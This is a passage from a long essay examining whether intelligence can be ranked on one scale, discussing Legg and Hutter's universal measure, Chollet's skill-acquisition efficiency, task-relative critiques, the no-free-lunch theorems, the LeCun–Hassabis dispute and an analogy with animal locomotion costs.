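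An agent that follows the simplest pattern can still do badly. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Every "yes" has earned the player a note, so in the thirteenth round any sensible player says "yes" again. The questioner pulls out a gun and shoots the player. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might have said "no" and lived. Legg and Hutter want to give the sensible player more credit, and their weighting does so on average, because a game that follows one rule throughout usually has a shorter program than a game with an exception in round thirteen.

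*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Preferring simple explanations is a good way to decide what to expect in an unfamiliar place, but it doesn't obviously follow that success in simple worlds should count for more. Legg and Hutter would reply that an agent never knows which world it is in, so the question of what to expect is hard to separate from the question of how much each success should count. That reply works only if simple worlds are more likely, which the formula assumes.

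### Which agents come out ahead

For simple agents, the measure gives sensible results. An agent that acts at random scores low because it can't exploit even the most obvious pattern. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low. It earns a high reward in chess, but chess has a small weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue is useless at everything else. Both score lower than a crude learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation and usually repeats it.

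That learner fails in a game that rewards the player only for doing something different from last time, because its table doesn't include its own previous action. An agent that remembers two turns back can win. But it does badly on a playground slide where resting at the bottom gives a small reward each turn, while climbing gives nothing until the agent slides down for a much larger reward. An agent must add up the next two rewards to see that climbing is worthwhile. Each agent can do nearly everything the previous one could, and more, so its score is higher.

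AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, is at the top of the scale. It considers every computable environment it might be in, weights each one by its simplicity and by how well it fits what has happened so far, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run AIXI, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for an arbitrary environment. For the same reason, nobody can calculate Υ exactly for any realistic agent. Legg and Hutter accept this because they were proposing a definition, not a test. Mathematicians similarly define a random sequence as one with no exploitable pattern, even though they can check for only some of the possible patterns in a given sequence. A practical test of universal intelligence could likewise try an agent on a large sample of environments.

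Legg and Hutter don't estimate where a person would fall on their scale. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses, and Legg and Hutter wonder whether a human would score much higher than some learning algorithms. So the measure puts people and machines on one scale in principle, but it does not yet show which score higher.

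The measure also ignores how an agent works. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an impossibly large table, and argued that it would have no intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that an agent with a high score succeeds in a huge range of situations, and they do not care whether it uses a clever algorithm or an enormous table. If their measure works, it supports the claim that all minds have a place in one ranking, but not that higher-ranked minds have more of some inner capacity.

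### The weights depend on the programming language

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. A program for chess is shorter in a language with a built-in command for setting up a chessboard than in most others. Legg and Hutter therefore have to choose a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, which amounts to choosing a language.

Suppose there are only two environments, a and b. Agent X earns 0.9 in a and 0.1 in b, while agent Y earns 0.2 in a and 0.9 in b. In one language, the shortest programs for a and b take 1 and 3 bits, which gives the environments weights of 1/2 and 1/8. In another language, the lengths are swapped, and so are the weights.

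| | Reward in a | Reward in b | Score, weights 1/2 and 1/8 | Score, weights 1/8 and 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Y | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.48 |

X is more than twice as intelligent as Y in the first language, but Y is almost three times as intelligent as X in the second, even though neither agent's behavior has changed.

The choice of language can greatly change the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula, though computer scientists usually regard it as harmless. Any reference machine can imitate any other by running a translation program, so changing machines changes K by at most the length of that program, which is two bits in the example. Two bits are negligible in the complexity of a string a trillion bits long. But K is an exponent in the formula, so a difference of two bits multiplies a weight by up to 4, and a difference of twenty bits multiplies it by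 up to about a million.

This matters most for short programs. Almost all environments need more than 100 bits, according to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the ones that need 100 or fewer. A translator of a few dozen bits can completely rearrange those shorter environments.

Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change the ranking of agents. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that a suitable machine ranks AIXI, the most intelligent agent by the original measure, almost at the bottom of the scale. To construct such a machine, we first find the action with which AIXI begins. We then define an environment that never rewards an agent that begins with that action, and gives the maximum reward to an agent that begins with any other. Finally, we choose a reference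 machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight and leaves 0.1% for all the others. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, and every agent with a different first action scores at least 0.999.

The same trick can also raise an agent's score. For any agent that a computer can run, some reference machine brings it as close to the top score as we like. The machine gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the player does exactly what the favoured agent would do, but permanently stops giving rewards once the player does anything else. The favoured agent could be one that does nothing. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

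They also proved a result about dominance, which needs no weights. For any two agents that follow fixed rules and behave differently at some point, there is a computable environment that leads both to the point where they first differ, then gives the first agent the maximum reward forever and the second none. Another environment does the opposite. So no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. By including every environment, Legg and Hutter avoided favouring any species or culture, but gave up the only comparisons that don't depend on weights.

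### Looking for a natural language

The obvious defence is that nobody would choose such machines. Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple reference machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, and they reported that it had little effect on the order of the simple agents they compared. This is plausible when one agent does better than another in nearly every environment, as the crude learner does compared with the random agent. Leike and Hutter's theorems don't contradict this, because they show only that some machines reverse the ranking. Leike and Hutter themselves call the machines in their proofs unnatural.

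"Natural" is hard to define. The physicist Markus Müller tried to define it by how easily machines can imitate one another. He hoped that a long chain of imitations would settle into a stable pattern in which the simplest machines were the most common, but he found that no such pattern exists. Another suggestion is to accept only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to choose the standard machine.

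The suggestion wouldn't exclude much either. One kind of rigged machine makes AIXI copy a favoured agent for as long as that agent can expect more than a thousandth of the maximum reward. This machine needs only about 10 extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. For an ordinary machine to run the rigged machine's programs, the translator has to include a description of the favoured agent, but that description is also short if the agent does nothing.

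Others have tried to fix a point on the scale. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls it natural to choose symmetric weights, so that an agent acting at random scores 1/2. This is a sensible midpoint, and an agent that scores below it does worse than random. But many different weightings share this midpoint, and they can rank other agents differently.

Leike and Hutter end by treating AIXI as a relative theory of intelligence, with a separate, precise scale for each reference machine. To get a single scale, defenders would need to justify choosing one machine with a reason that people who favour different agents could all accept, and so far they have not found one.

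The agent with the highest average performance over all possible worlds may not be the best one in this world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to be a passenger in a car driven by AIXI, the agent with that highest average. Google's driving system would do better on the road because its designers gave it a great deal of knowledge about roads, although it would do worse in environments that have nothing to do with driving.

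### Chollet's measure of learning

Legg and Hutter could answer that the car's designers supplied knowledge, which is different from intelligence. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) bases its own measure on this distinction. A person who plays excellent chess must have learned the game, so the skill is good evidence of an ability to learn. For a program, it is much weaker evidence. Chollet argues that developers can produce any level of skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited practice. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it had.

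In simplified form, each task contributes

value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and a system's intelligence is the average over all tasks within a stated scope. The full formula also averages over the different courses of training that the system might go through.

Chollet defines the last three terms by the lengths of programs, as Legg and Hutter do with environments. The reference point is the shortest program that performs a task well enough. Priors are the share of that program that the system already has before training. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives during training, measured against the length of the same program. If a fast learner understands a task after ten lessons, the next ninety do not count against it, but all hundred count against a slow learner who needs them.

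Generalization difficulty is how much the task requires beyond what the training examples required. Suppose a system learns to label points on a line from the examples −0.75, labelled "false", and 0.15, labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits them is "true if above zero". If the next point is −0.1 and its correct label is "true", that rule fails, but a longer program that stores the examples and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. A system gets more credit for finding a program that works on later cases the more that program differs from the shortest one that fits the examples.

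Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5. Both started with priors of 0.1, but the first needed 0.3 units of experience and the second needed 0.7. If value and skill are both 1, the first scores 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.25 and the second scores 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.625, so the first is twice as intelligent on this task. A program that starts with a finished strategy scores close to zero because it has nothing left to generalize.

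Legg and Hutter don't treat efficiency as part of intelligence itself. They argue that nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Slow learning does lower an agent's score on their measure, but only because the agent misses rewards while it learns. Chollet defines intelligence in terms of efficiency, by which he mostly means efficient use of information. He accepts that for other purposes one might count computing time, energy or the risks that a system runs while learning. A program that learned from very few examples but used a great deal of electricity would rank high on information efficiency and low on energy efficiency.

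### Why Chollet wants a scope

Chollet rejects a single absolute scale, and his main evidence is how uneven human abilities are. People can quickly find a close-to-shortest route through a handful of points on a map. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. People are excellent at fitting flat shapes together, much worse with solid ones, and unable to do it in four dimensions. He concludes that human intelligence is broad but specialised, and that g reflects what is common to tests that humans are able to take.

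Someone therefore has to decide first which tasks belong to the scope and how valuable each one is. Chollet says that the value of a scope is subjective, and he would give no weight to tasks that are irrelevant to human life. Two systems can then be compared fairly only if both can learn the tasks in the scope, both reach the same level of skill, and both start with similar built-in knowledge. The system that needs less experience is the more intelligent one. An octopus and a chess program have hardly any learnable tasks in common, so Chollet's method can't be used to compare their intelligence.

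Like the earlier formula, Chollet's relies on program lengths that depend on the choice of programming language and that nobody can compute exactly. The choice of language matters less when the programs are long, because he divides one length by another. In practice he replaced the formula with a set of visual puzzles called ARC, which assume only knowledge that he thinks humans are born with, such as that objects persist and that small numbers can be added.

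He does not present his definition as the only correct one. Readers can see where its weights come from and dispute them, which is an advantage over Legg and Hutter's definition. This makes it a better guide for research, but he gives up the aim of covering every kind of agent.

### Abilities that evolution did not prepare

Many people who believe in general intelligence don't rely on any formula. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two writers on the dangers of AI, make the informal case in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, from the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe intelligence in terms of predicting (working out what will happen) and steering (acting to bring about a chosen result). They consider an intelligence more general if it can predict and steer in a wider range of environments.

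Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans have a versatile ability to learn, and that mice have much less of it. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles an hour and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface, but neither can do what the other does. Humans have flown faster than the falcon and dived deeper than the whale, in machines they designed. Early humans rarely made anything more complex than a spear, so they were not selected for this kind of engineering. Genes could not have carried instructions for building submarines or Moon rockets, so people must have learned to build them.

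This argument doesn't depend on Spearman's g, which describes differences between people. Yudkowsky and Soares are asking what people share that mice lack. If every human had the same test scores, there would be no g, but humans would still be the only animals that build submarines.

They add that generality comes in degrees. Deep Blue could play chess and nothing else, not even draughts. The methods behind AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, were more flexible. A variant broke records in chess and also learned Atari video games, but it still couldn't fetch milk from a shop. Likewise, someone who studies a map of a new town can find more places than someone who memorises three routes, even if the second person is faster on those three.

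Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no formal measure of generality. They can say that humans are more general than fruit flies, but not how to quantify environments and challenges so that "a wider range" has an exact meaning. They find this unsatisfying and wish people understood generality better before trying to build it.

### A scale or a rough ordering

Their examples do support an ordering, because the range of tasks one learner can master nearly contains the other's. Humans can learn almost everything a mouse can and a great deal more, and AlphaGo's successors can learn chess as well as Go. But there are exceptions to such orderings. Deep Blue beats almost everyone at chess, and a ten-line program that stores a long random password will beat any genius at guessing it. Ranking humans above these programs means giving such tasks little weight, a choice that hardly anybody would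 dispute.

However, this ordering cannot rank every pair of agents. It cannot rank a program that can learn any board game against one that can learn to translate any language, because neither range of skills contains the other. Counting the skills in each range doesn't solve this, because it is unclear what counts as one skill. Atari games might be a single domain or several dozen. The ordering also doesn't measure the distance between agents, so it can't be used to tell whether humans are further ahead of mice than mice are of fruit flies.

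The evidence is also selective. Flight, submarines and Moon rockets are on the list because humans succeeded at them. Abilities that no human could ever learn produce no such achievements, so we are unlikely to think of them when we list what a general learner can do. Chollet looks at similar achievements and agrees that people have gone remarkably far beyond the tasks that shaped their evolution. But he pays more attention to the failures, such as finding the longest route and reasoning in four dimensions, and concludes that people are specialists.

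No individual could design a submarine without metallurgy, mathematics and written records from earlier generations, so part of the gap between what humans and mice can achieve is a gap between a civilisation and an animal. A defender of a single measure can fairly reply that mice have never built a civilisation and that no amount of teaching would get a mouse to design a submarine. That makes it hard to deny that human minds differ from mouse minds in some very general way, but we still can't tell from this how much of the gap to attribute to one person's brain.

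Humans and mice differ so much in ability that almost any reasonable list of tasks will rank humans higher. But when a person and an AI system can each learn many things the other can't, the choice of tasks may determine which ranks higher.

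## The view that intelligence exists only relative to tasks

If the choice of tasks can decide which of two agents ranks higher, "more intelligent" may work like "closer". Leeds is closer to Edinburgh than Bristol is, but Bristol is closer to Cardiff, and neither city is simply closer. On the task-relative view, a claim that one agent is more intelligent than another is likewise incomplete without a set of tasks and environments.

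Some arguments for this view would show that a single scale is arbitrary, because equally reasonable people could build it in different ways and rank the same agents in opposite orders. Others would show only that it is incomplete, because it leaves out some information or can't rank some pairs of agents. A ranking of cities by population is incomplete because it leaves out their climate, but Tokyo does have more people than Leeds. A ranking by "quality of life" is arbitrary if Vienna comes above Sydney when trams count for more than beaches and below it when they count for less.

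### Too many goals to weigh

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue against what they call the linear model of intelligence, in which we can at least roughly rank all intelligent beings from less to more intelligent. Forecasts of an "intelligence explosion" sometimes rely on this model, because intelligence can grow exponentially only if it is a single quantity.

They define intelligence as a capacity to achieve goals in environments, and their objection about weights depends on this definition. They argue that there are so many possible goals and environments that nobody has a definitive way to sort them into types, let alone weight them.

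How we sort tasks into types can change a ranking, even if every type counts equally. Suppose a program beats a person at chess, Go and draughts, while the person is better at cooking and driving. The program wins 3–2 if we treat each task as its own type, but the person wins 2–1 if we treat board games as a single type.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel find it hard to justify avoiding this problem by making human abilities the standard, as many definitions of human-level AI do. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, although they are bad at spelling, and people are helpless in most places in the universe, including the deep sea and the centre of a star. Calling a language model stupid because it fails on a server in the desert with no power would be about as fair as a dolphin judging us by our skills in the ocean.

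However, they concede that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure of narrowness, so rival measures can rank some pairs of agents the same way. Similarly, no single basket of goods is the correct one for measuring inflation, but if every price doubles, every basket shows the same rise. Baskets give different figures only when prices change at different rates. The argument therefore shows that a score of 3.56 is arbitrary, and that the order of two agents with very different strengths often is too, but not that every comparison is arbitrary. This is still enough to rule out a single scale in the full sense, because such a scale has to rank every pair.

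### One odd failure and one high score

Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that neither a strange failure nor an outstanding score at one task is enough to show whether a system has broad abilities.

Image classifiers, programs that label what is in a picture, illustrate the first warning. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, but the program labels it wrongly. Critics have concluded that such programs don't understand the categories they use. No person would confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle, so if intelligence were one quantity, that mistake might place a program far below us. If intelligence has many dimensions, the mistake on its own shows only a gap in the program's abilities. People have gaps too, and optical illusions might look ridiculous to a being that didn't suffer from them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas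 and colleagues, who found that the programs respond consistently to features of the altered pictures that people can't see.

The second warning applies to language models that do well on IQ tests. In both cases, the mistake is to assume that performance on one task predicts performance on others in machines as it does in people. Someone who can't tell a strawberry from a poodle would probably have trouble with many other things, but the same may not be true of a system built so differently.

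These warnings are sound, but they concern a single task or a small range of tasks. Failure at hundreds of unrelated tasks would be good evidence that a system's abilities were narrow.

### No task is the general one

Barack and Jaegle (2022) go further in *Extended Intelligence*, arguing that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context, never to the agent alone. Their example, adapted from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, involves three men with Alzheimer's disease. Otto sets out across Manhattan for the Metropolitan Museum with nothing to help him, and eventually gets there because the streets form a regular grid. Notto has a notebook with directions and arrives much sooner. Wotto has lost his phone in the woods, where there is no grid, and can only wander. The three men may have the same memory problems, so the differences in how well they do come from the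 notebook and the surroundings.

Barack and Jaegle argue from three premises that the intelligence of different agents is incommensurable, by which they mean that any measure of it is relative to an agent and a context. The first premise is that intelligence is a disposition to perform tasks. The second is that how well an agent performs depends on its context, and that changing the context can change the task itself, as when a maths exam allows calculators. The third is that there is no general task that could test an agent's ability to do tasks in general.

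One thought experiment compares Fred, a master maker of stone axes in prehistoric times, with George, who pushes buttons in an automated factory in the year 3000. George makes far better tools with far less effort. He would easily beat Fred on a modern aptitude test, but Fred would win any test of the skills his own world required. Raising both from infancy in George's world might not settle which of them is more intelligent. Fred owed his success partly to the family he was born into and to his ability to submit to years of strict apprenticeship, and these might help him or hold him back in the year 3000.

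Plants need carbon dioxide to make oxygen, yet nobody counts the carbon dioxide in the air as part of the plant. Manhattan's grid may likewise be something Otto's intelligence needs without being part of what is intelligent. Barack and Jaegle call this problem profound. They answer that something outside the agent belongs to the intelligent system only if it helps with some types of task and not with others. This rules out oxygen, which Otto needs for everything he does. The same test would rule out Otto himself, so they have to make an exception for the agent. This looks a little contrived, but the question of a single scale doesn't depend on it, because every test takes place in some context even if intelligence belongs to the agent alone.

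"Incommensurable" is a stronger word than the argument supports. Speed is also relative, since a passenger walking down a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the ground, but we can still compare two passengers if we use the same reference point for both. Barack and Jaegle likewise accept that researchers can compare agents on a fixed set of tasks in a fixed context, as long as they don't call the result general.

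A general ranking would require combining results from many contexts, which brings back the problem of weights. Barack and Jaegle describe two agents who take two tests. A scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, while B scores 0.5 on both. Averaging the scores gives a tie, but if we multiply them because we think an agent needs both abilities, B leads by 0.25 to 0. This dependence on the formula shows that a ranking is arbitrary, whereas the argument from context shows only that a score is incomplete until we know where and how the agent earned it.

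Barack and Jaegle also claim that artificial general intelligence is impossible in the strict sense. They consider the objection that someone might build a system better than the smartest human at every task people now do. They reply that such a system would exist only in a world with new technology, in which human abilities would have changed too. That may be true, but if the system also beat those better-equipped people at every task, the new context would not change the comparison.

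Their view does allow for correlations between tests. They argue that a person's g measures how well that person does on certain tests in classroom-like settings, and that researchers have to find out whether it is linked to performance on other tasks. They think the links beyond academic testing are weak, which is too dismissive, since test scores do predict job performance to some extent. But a supporter of the task-relative view can explain such links, as Thomson did, by saying that different tasks draw on some of the same abilities.

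### Many dimensions

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) went further in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his blog The Technium, concluding that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He argues that intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, such as deduction, spatial reasoning and long-term memory, and that each varies along its own dimension. Animals and machines combine them in different ways. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, though it is less capable in other respects. Kelly compares ranking intelligence on a ladder to the old belief that evolution is a ladder with humans at the top. Biologists can instead draw all living species around the edge of a circle, each at the end of an equally long line of descent.

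"Smarter than humans" can have a clear meaning even if, as Kelly argues, intelligence has many dimensions. Boxes have three dimensions, but a box that is longer, wider and taller than another is bigger. Likewise, a machine that beat people at every kind of thinking would be smarter than people, however those kinds were weighted. Kelly predicts that machines will exceed us in many dimensions but that no single machine will do everything better than we do. That prediction could turn out to be true or false, so "smarter than humans" must have at least one clear meaning. His argument does show that a single scale would be incomplete, because there may be no natural way to rank a squirrel against a chess program.

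He bases the prediction on the engineering rule that nobody can make one device the best at everything. A post on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss the dangers of AI, illustrates a similar idea with numbers. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* describes minds with three abilities, social, spatial and scientific, and assumes that a mind with scores of 10, 10 and 10 takes as much effort to build as one with 20, 20 and 5, or one with 100, 5 and 5. If a mind's power is the product of its scores, these minds have powers of 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most specialised is the most powerful.

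The numbers are invented, and the trade-off holds only for minds with the same resources. A modern phone takes better pictures than the first digital cameras did and calculates better than a pocket calculator, because its makers had far better components. Likewise, a machine with much greater resources than a brain could outperform people at every task, even if a specialised machine outperformed it at each one.

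### A name for success

Another LessWrong post, *The Futility of Intelligence* by XiXiDu, objects to using the word "intelligence" as an explanation. People say that an AI would take over the world by using its superhuman intelligence to invent new technology. XiXiDu suggests deleting "intelligence" from such sentences, or replacing it with "magic", and checking whether they predict anything different. He thinks they don't, because an explanation should tell us what to expect and "intelligence" only repeats that the agent will succeed.

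A commenter who writes as Yvain compares "intelligent" with "fast". Saying that a cheetah won a race because it was fast rules out that it had a head start. Likewise, saying that General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent leaves a great deal unexplained, but it rules out that he had a bigger army or better weapons.

Luck is harder to rule out. Another commenter points out that if the battles are even, one in sixteen ordinary generals will win four in a row by chance. Yvain replies that such a general is still probably skilled, and puts the chance above 90%. That figure assumes that half of all generals are good enough to win every time. If only one in a hundred is, the chance falls to about 14%. Even if the general is skilled, he might be skilled only at tactics.

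We could test whether a general is intelligent by giving him something else to do. Yvain notes that a dog would make a terrible general, chess player, mathematician and chef, no matter how we trained it. Calling someone intelligent therefore explains something when success at some tasks lets us predict success at others. It explains nothing if the only evidence for the general's intelligence is the battles he won. XiXiDu's complaint is fair for many uses of the word, but it doesn't count against a scale. Another commenter says people once used "iron ore" for rocks from which they could get iron, without knowing why those rocks yielded it. The name was useful even before people had that explanation.

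### The no-free-lunch theorem

Many writers support the task-relative view with the no-free-lunch theorems, which the physicist David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. According to these theorems, every method of learning or searching does equally well on average if all possible problems count equally.

Suppose, for example, that two forecasters see the weather on two days and have to predict the third. If each day is either dry (0) or wet (1), there are eight possible three-day sequences. One forecaster predicts the same weather as on the second day, and the other predicts the opposite.

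| First two days | Possible sequences | "Same" is right for | "Opposite" is right for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 000, 001 | 000 | 001 |
| 01 | 010, 011 | 011 | 010 |
| 10 | 100, 101 | 100 | 101 |
| 11 | 110, 111 | 111 | 110 |

Each forecaster is right for four of the eight possible three-day sequences of wet and dry days. Each combination of weather on the first two days appears in two sequences, one with a dry third day and one with a wet one, so any prediction is right for exactly one of them. All sixteen possible rules for predicting the third day from the first two are therefore right for four sequences.

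Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a simple general version of the no-free-lunch result. If a program has to sort things into two categories and every way of sorting them is equally likely, it will get about half of the new cases wrong, however many examples it has seen, because the examples contain no information about the new cases. On the same assumption, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies. They think this shows what is wrong with counting all problems equally.

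Suppose instead that each day has a 90% chance of being like the day before. The forecaster who predicts the same weather is now right 90% of the time, and the other only 10%. Real problems seem to be more like this. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the learning problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that neural networks are well suited to it. If so, one learner can do well at many tasks.

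Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state exactly when the theorem holds for search problems. One such problem is finding the highest point on a map by checking one place at a time. All search methods do equally well over a set of maps only if the set includes every map that can be made by shuffling the heights on any of its maps, and each map is as likely as its shuffled versions. Real landscapes don't meet this condition, because neighbouring places usually have similar heights and shuffling destroys that pattern. Igel and Toussaint expect few practical problems to meet it either.

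In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) agrees that the theorem is not a reason to count all problems equally. But he warns that showing some problems are more likely than others isn't enough to justify preferring one method. Suppose most sequences begin with two dry days, but the third day is still as likely to be wet as dry. The sequences are no longer equally likely, yet every forecaster is still right about the third day half the time. And where the weather usually alternates, the forecaster who predicts the opposite of today's weather does better. To prefer one method, we have to know something about the world that favours it.

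We learn such things from experience. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the equal-likelihood assumption absurd for any real situation, but admits that trusting experience because it has been reliable so far is circular. This old problem applies to all of science, and it gives no special reason to doubt that some agents are better learners than others.

Some people on both sides misuse the theorem. In *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy claims that an AI could escape it by containing many methods and choosing the right one for each problem. But a method for choosing methods is also a method, so the theorem applies to it too. Wolpert compares a scientist who uses whichever method did best on earlier data with one who uses whichever did worst. Over all possible problems, they do equally well. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* sets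 the theorem aside on the grounds that an agent needs to do well only in almost all environments. But almost all conceivable problems have no pattern, so this can only mean almost all the environments that agents actually encounter. The theorem doesn't show that specialists beat generalists either, because specialists also tie over all possible problems.

The theorem does show that nobody can rank learners without assuming which problems count. Facts about the world, such as how often neighbouring places have similar heights, can settle part of this but not how much each problem matters, so the choice remains partly arbitrary. A squirrel and a programmer, for example, spend their days on different problems.

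### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 two prominent AI researchers argued in public about whether human intelligence is general. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that one of them, Yann LeCun, then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that people only seem general to themselves. He gave the example of chess, which computers play far better than people because people lack the speed and memory to explore as many sequences of moves.

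Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but he described brains as approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. He argued that a system of this kind can, in principle, learn anything computable. He also acknowledged that people play chess imperfectly, but was more impressed that a species that evolved to hunt and gather had invented it.

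LeCun had earlier given a better example, which Yampolskiy quotes. About a million nerve fibres connect each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut and reconnected them in a random but fixed order. The brain would receive the same information as before, but LeCun is sure that nobody would learn to see as well, even after an operation in infancy, because the visual cortex is wired for signals from neighbouring points to arrive side by side. Nobody has tried this on a person. If he is right, a brain can't learn some things well even when it has all the information.

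LeCun and three co-authors continued the argument in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, because they think human intelligence is neither. They argue that people's limited time, memory and attention let them handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and that human intelligence feels general only because people can't perceive their blind spots.

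The number of possible problems is enormous. A rule that answers yes or no on the basis of ten yes-or-no facts has to cover 1,024 combinations, so there are 2 to the power of 1,024 such rules, a number with more than 300 digits. Yet a person with a notebook could write down any one of these rules as a table of 1,024 lines and follow it, which supports Hassabis's view. For a rule that used a million facts, a full table would be too large for any brain or computer, which supports LeCun's. But if this limit makes people specialists, it makes every physical system a specialist, so it can't distinguish a person's intelligence from a mouse's.

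Much of the disagreement is therefore about how to use the word "general". Hassabis means what a system could learn if time and memory were no obstacle, and LeCun means what a person can actually learn to do well. People can learn chess but play it worse than computers, which is consistent with both meanings. LeCun isn't really arguing against a single scale, since Yampolskiy also quotes him as saying that we can talk about rat-level, cat-level and human-level intelligence, which sounds like a ranking.

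### Measuring how fast a system adapts

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing the goal of artificial general intelligence with one they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system would reach it if it could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. It wouldn't have to be good at all of these tasks at once. They expect different AIs to fold proteins and fold laundry, because a system that has to do both will usually do worse than a specialist with the same resources, unless it contains specialised parts.

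They reject existing definitions of general intelligence for being inconsistent, impossible to achieve or impossible to assess. They consider Chollet's inconsistent because he calls human intelligence general while admitting that it is general only in a limited sense. OpenAI's definition, which requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, is impossible to assess because the list of tasks would keep growing. They call Legg and Hutter's impossible to achieve, since finite resources spread over infinitely many environments leave almost nothing for each. That criticism is mistaken because Legg and Hutter defined a measure, and an agent can have a score on it without coming near the maximum. Their weights also let an agent neglect nearly all environments and lose very little of its score.

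Goldfeder and colleagues would measure how quickly a system acquires new skills, rather than test it on a fixed list of them. This is close to Chollet's measure, as they acknowledge, but they don't want to use human performance as the standard. They also leave out his correction for what the system knew at the start. Without it, a slow learner that had already practised many similar tasks would seem to adapt very quickly.

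Learning speed still has to be measured on particular tasks. If one system is quicker to learn translation and another is quicker to learn to predict protein shapes, which ranks higher again depends on how the tasks are weighted. Goldfeder and colleagues say that only tasks with utility count, but they deliberately leave utility undefined, mentioning economic value and agreement within society as possible definitions. Until someone chooses a definition, their measure is as arbitrary as the scales that Chilson and Schwitzgebel criticise. The goal itself doesn't have this problem for human tasks, because a system that could learn to beat people at all of them would meet that part of the definition whatever the weights.

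## What comparing the efficiency of animal movement shows

Physiologists can precisely measure the energy, mass and distance involved in animal movement. If they still can't name the most efficient animal without first specifying the task, then finding a good unit for intelligence, which nobody has yet done, may not settle how to rank minds either.

### One measure for swimming, flying and running

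In 1972 the physiologist Knut Schmidt-Nielsen compared the energy that animals use to swim, fly and run. Large animals burn more energy than small ones, and fast running burns more per hour than slow running, so he needed a measure that allowed for both size and speed. He divided the rate at which an animal uses energy, in calories per gram of body mass per hour, by its speed in kilometres per hour. The hours cancel out, leaving the cost of transport, which is the energy needed to move one gram of animal one kilometre.

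A budgerigar, for example, uses about 105 calories per gram per hour in level flight. At 35 kilometres per hour, its cost of transport is 105 / 35 = 3 calories per gram per kilometre. (A calorie here is a thousandth of the kilocalorie on food labels.)

Schmidt-Nielsen plotted this energy use against body mass on logarithmic scales, where each step multiplies a quantity by the same factor. Swimmers, flyers and runners each fell close to their own straight line. At any given mass, running took the most energy, flying took much less, and swimming seemed to take even less.

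Animals of similar mass can differ greatly in the energy they need to move. An eel of about 240 grams uses roughly 0.33 to 0.42 calories per gram per kilometre to swim. A ground squirrel of the same mass needs about 3.2 to run, according to figures in Nudds, Codd and Sellers (2009), *Evidence for a Mass Dependent Step-Change in the Scaling of Efficiency*. A 40-gram quail needs about 5.8 to run, nearly twice what the slightly lighter budgerigar needs to fly.

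Flying takes less energy than running over the same distance, even though a bird has to hold itself up in the air. A migrating bird can fly more than 1,000 kilometres without stopping, while Schmidt-Nielsen found it hard to imagine a mouse running that far without food or water. Runners do hardly any work on their surroundings. They spend their energy on supporting their weight and on speeding up and slowing down the body and limbs at every step.

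### The cyclist and the condor

*Bicycle Technology* (Wilson, Scientific American, 1973) added a cyclist to a chart of animals and machines, using data mostly compiled by Vance Tucker. A person walking uses about 0.75 calories per gram per kilometre, more than a horse, a salmon or a jet airliner. On a bicycle, the same person uses about 0.15, a fifth as much. Walking takes more energy because the muscles have to hold the body up, raise and lower it, and keep starting and stopping the legs. A cyclist sits, and each leg lifts the other as it pushes.

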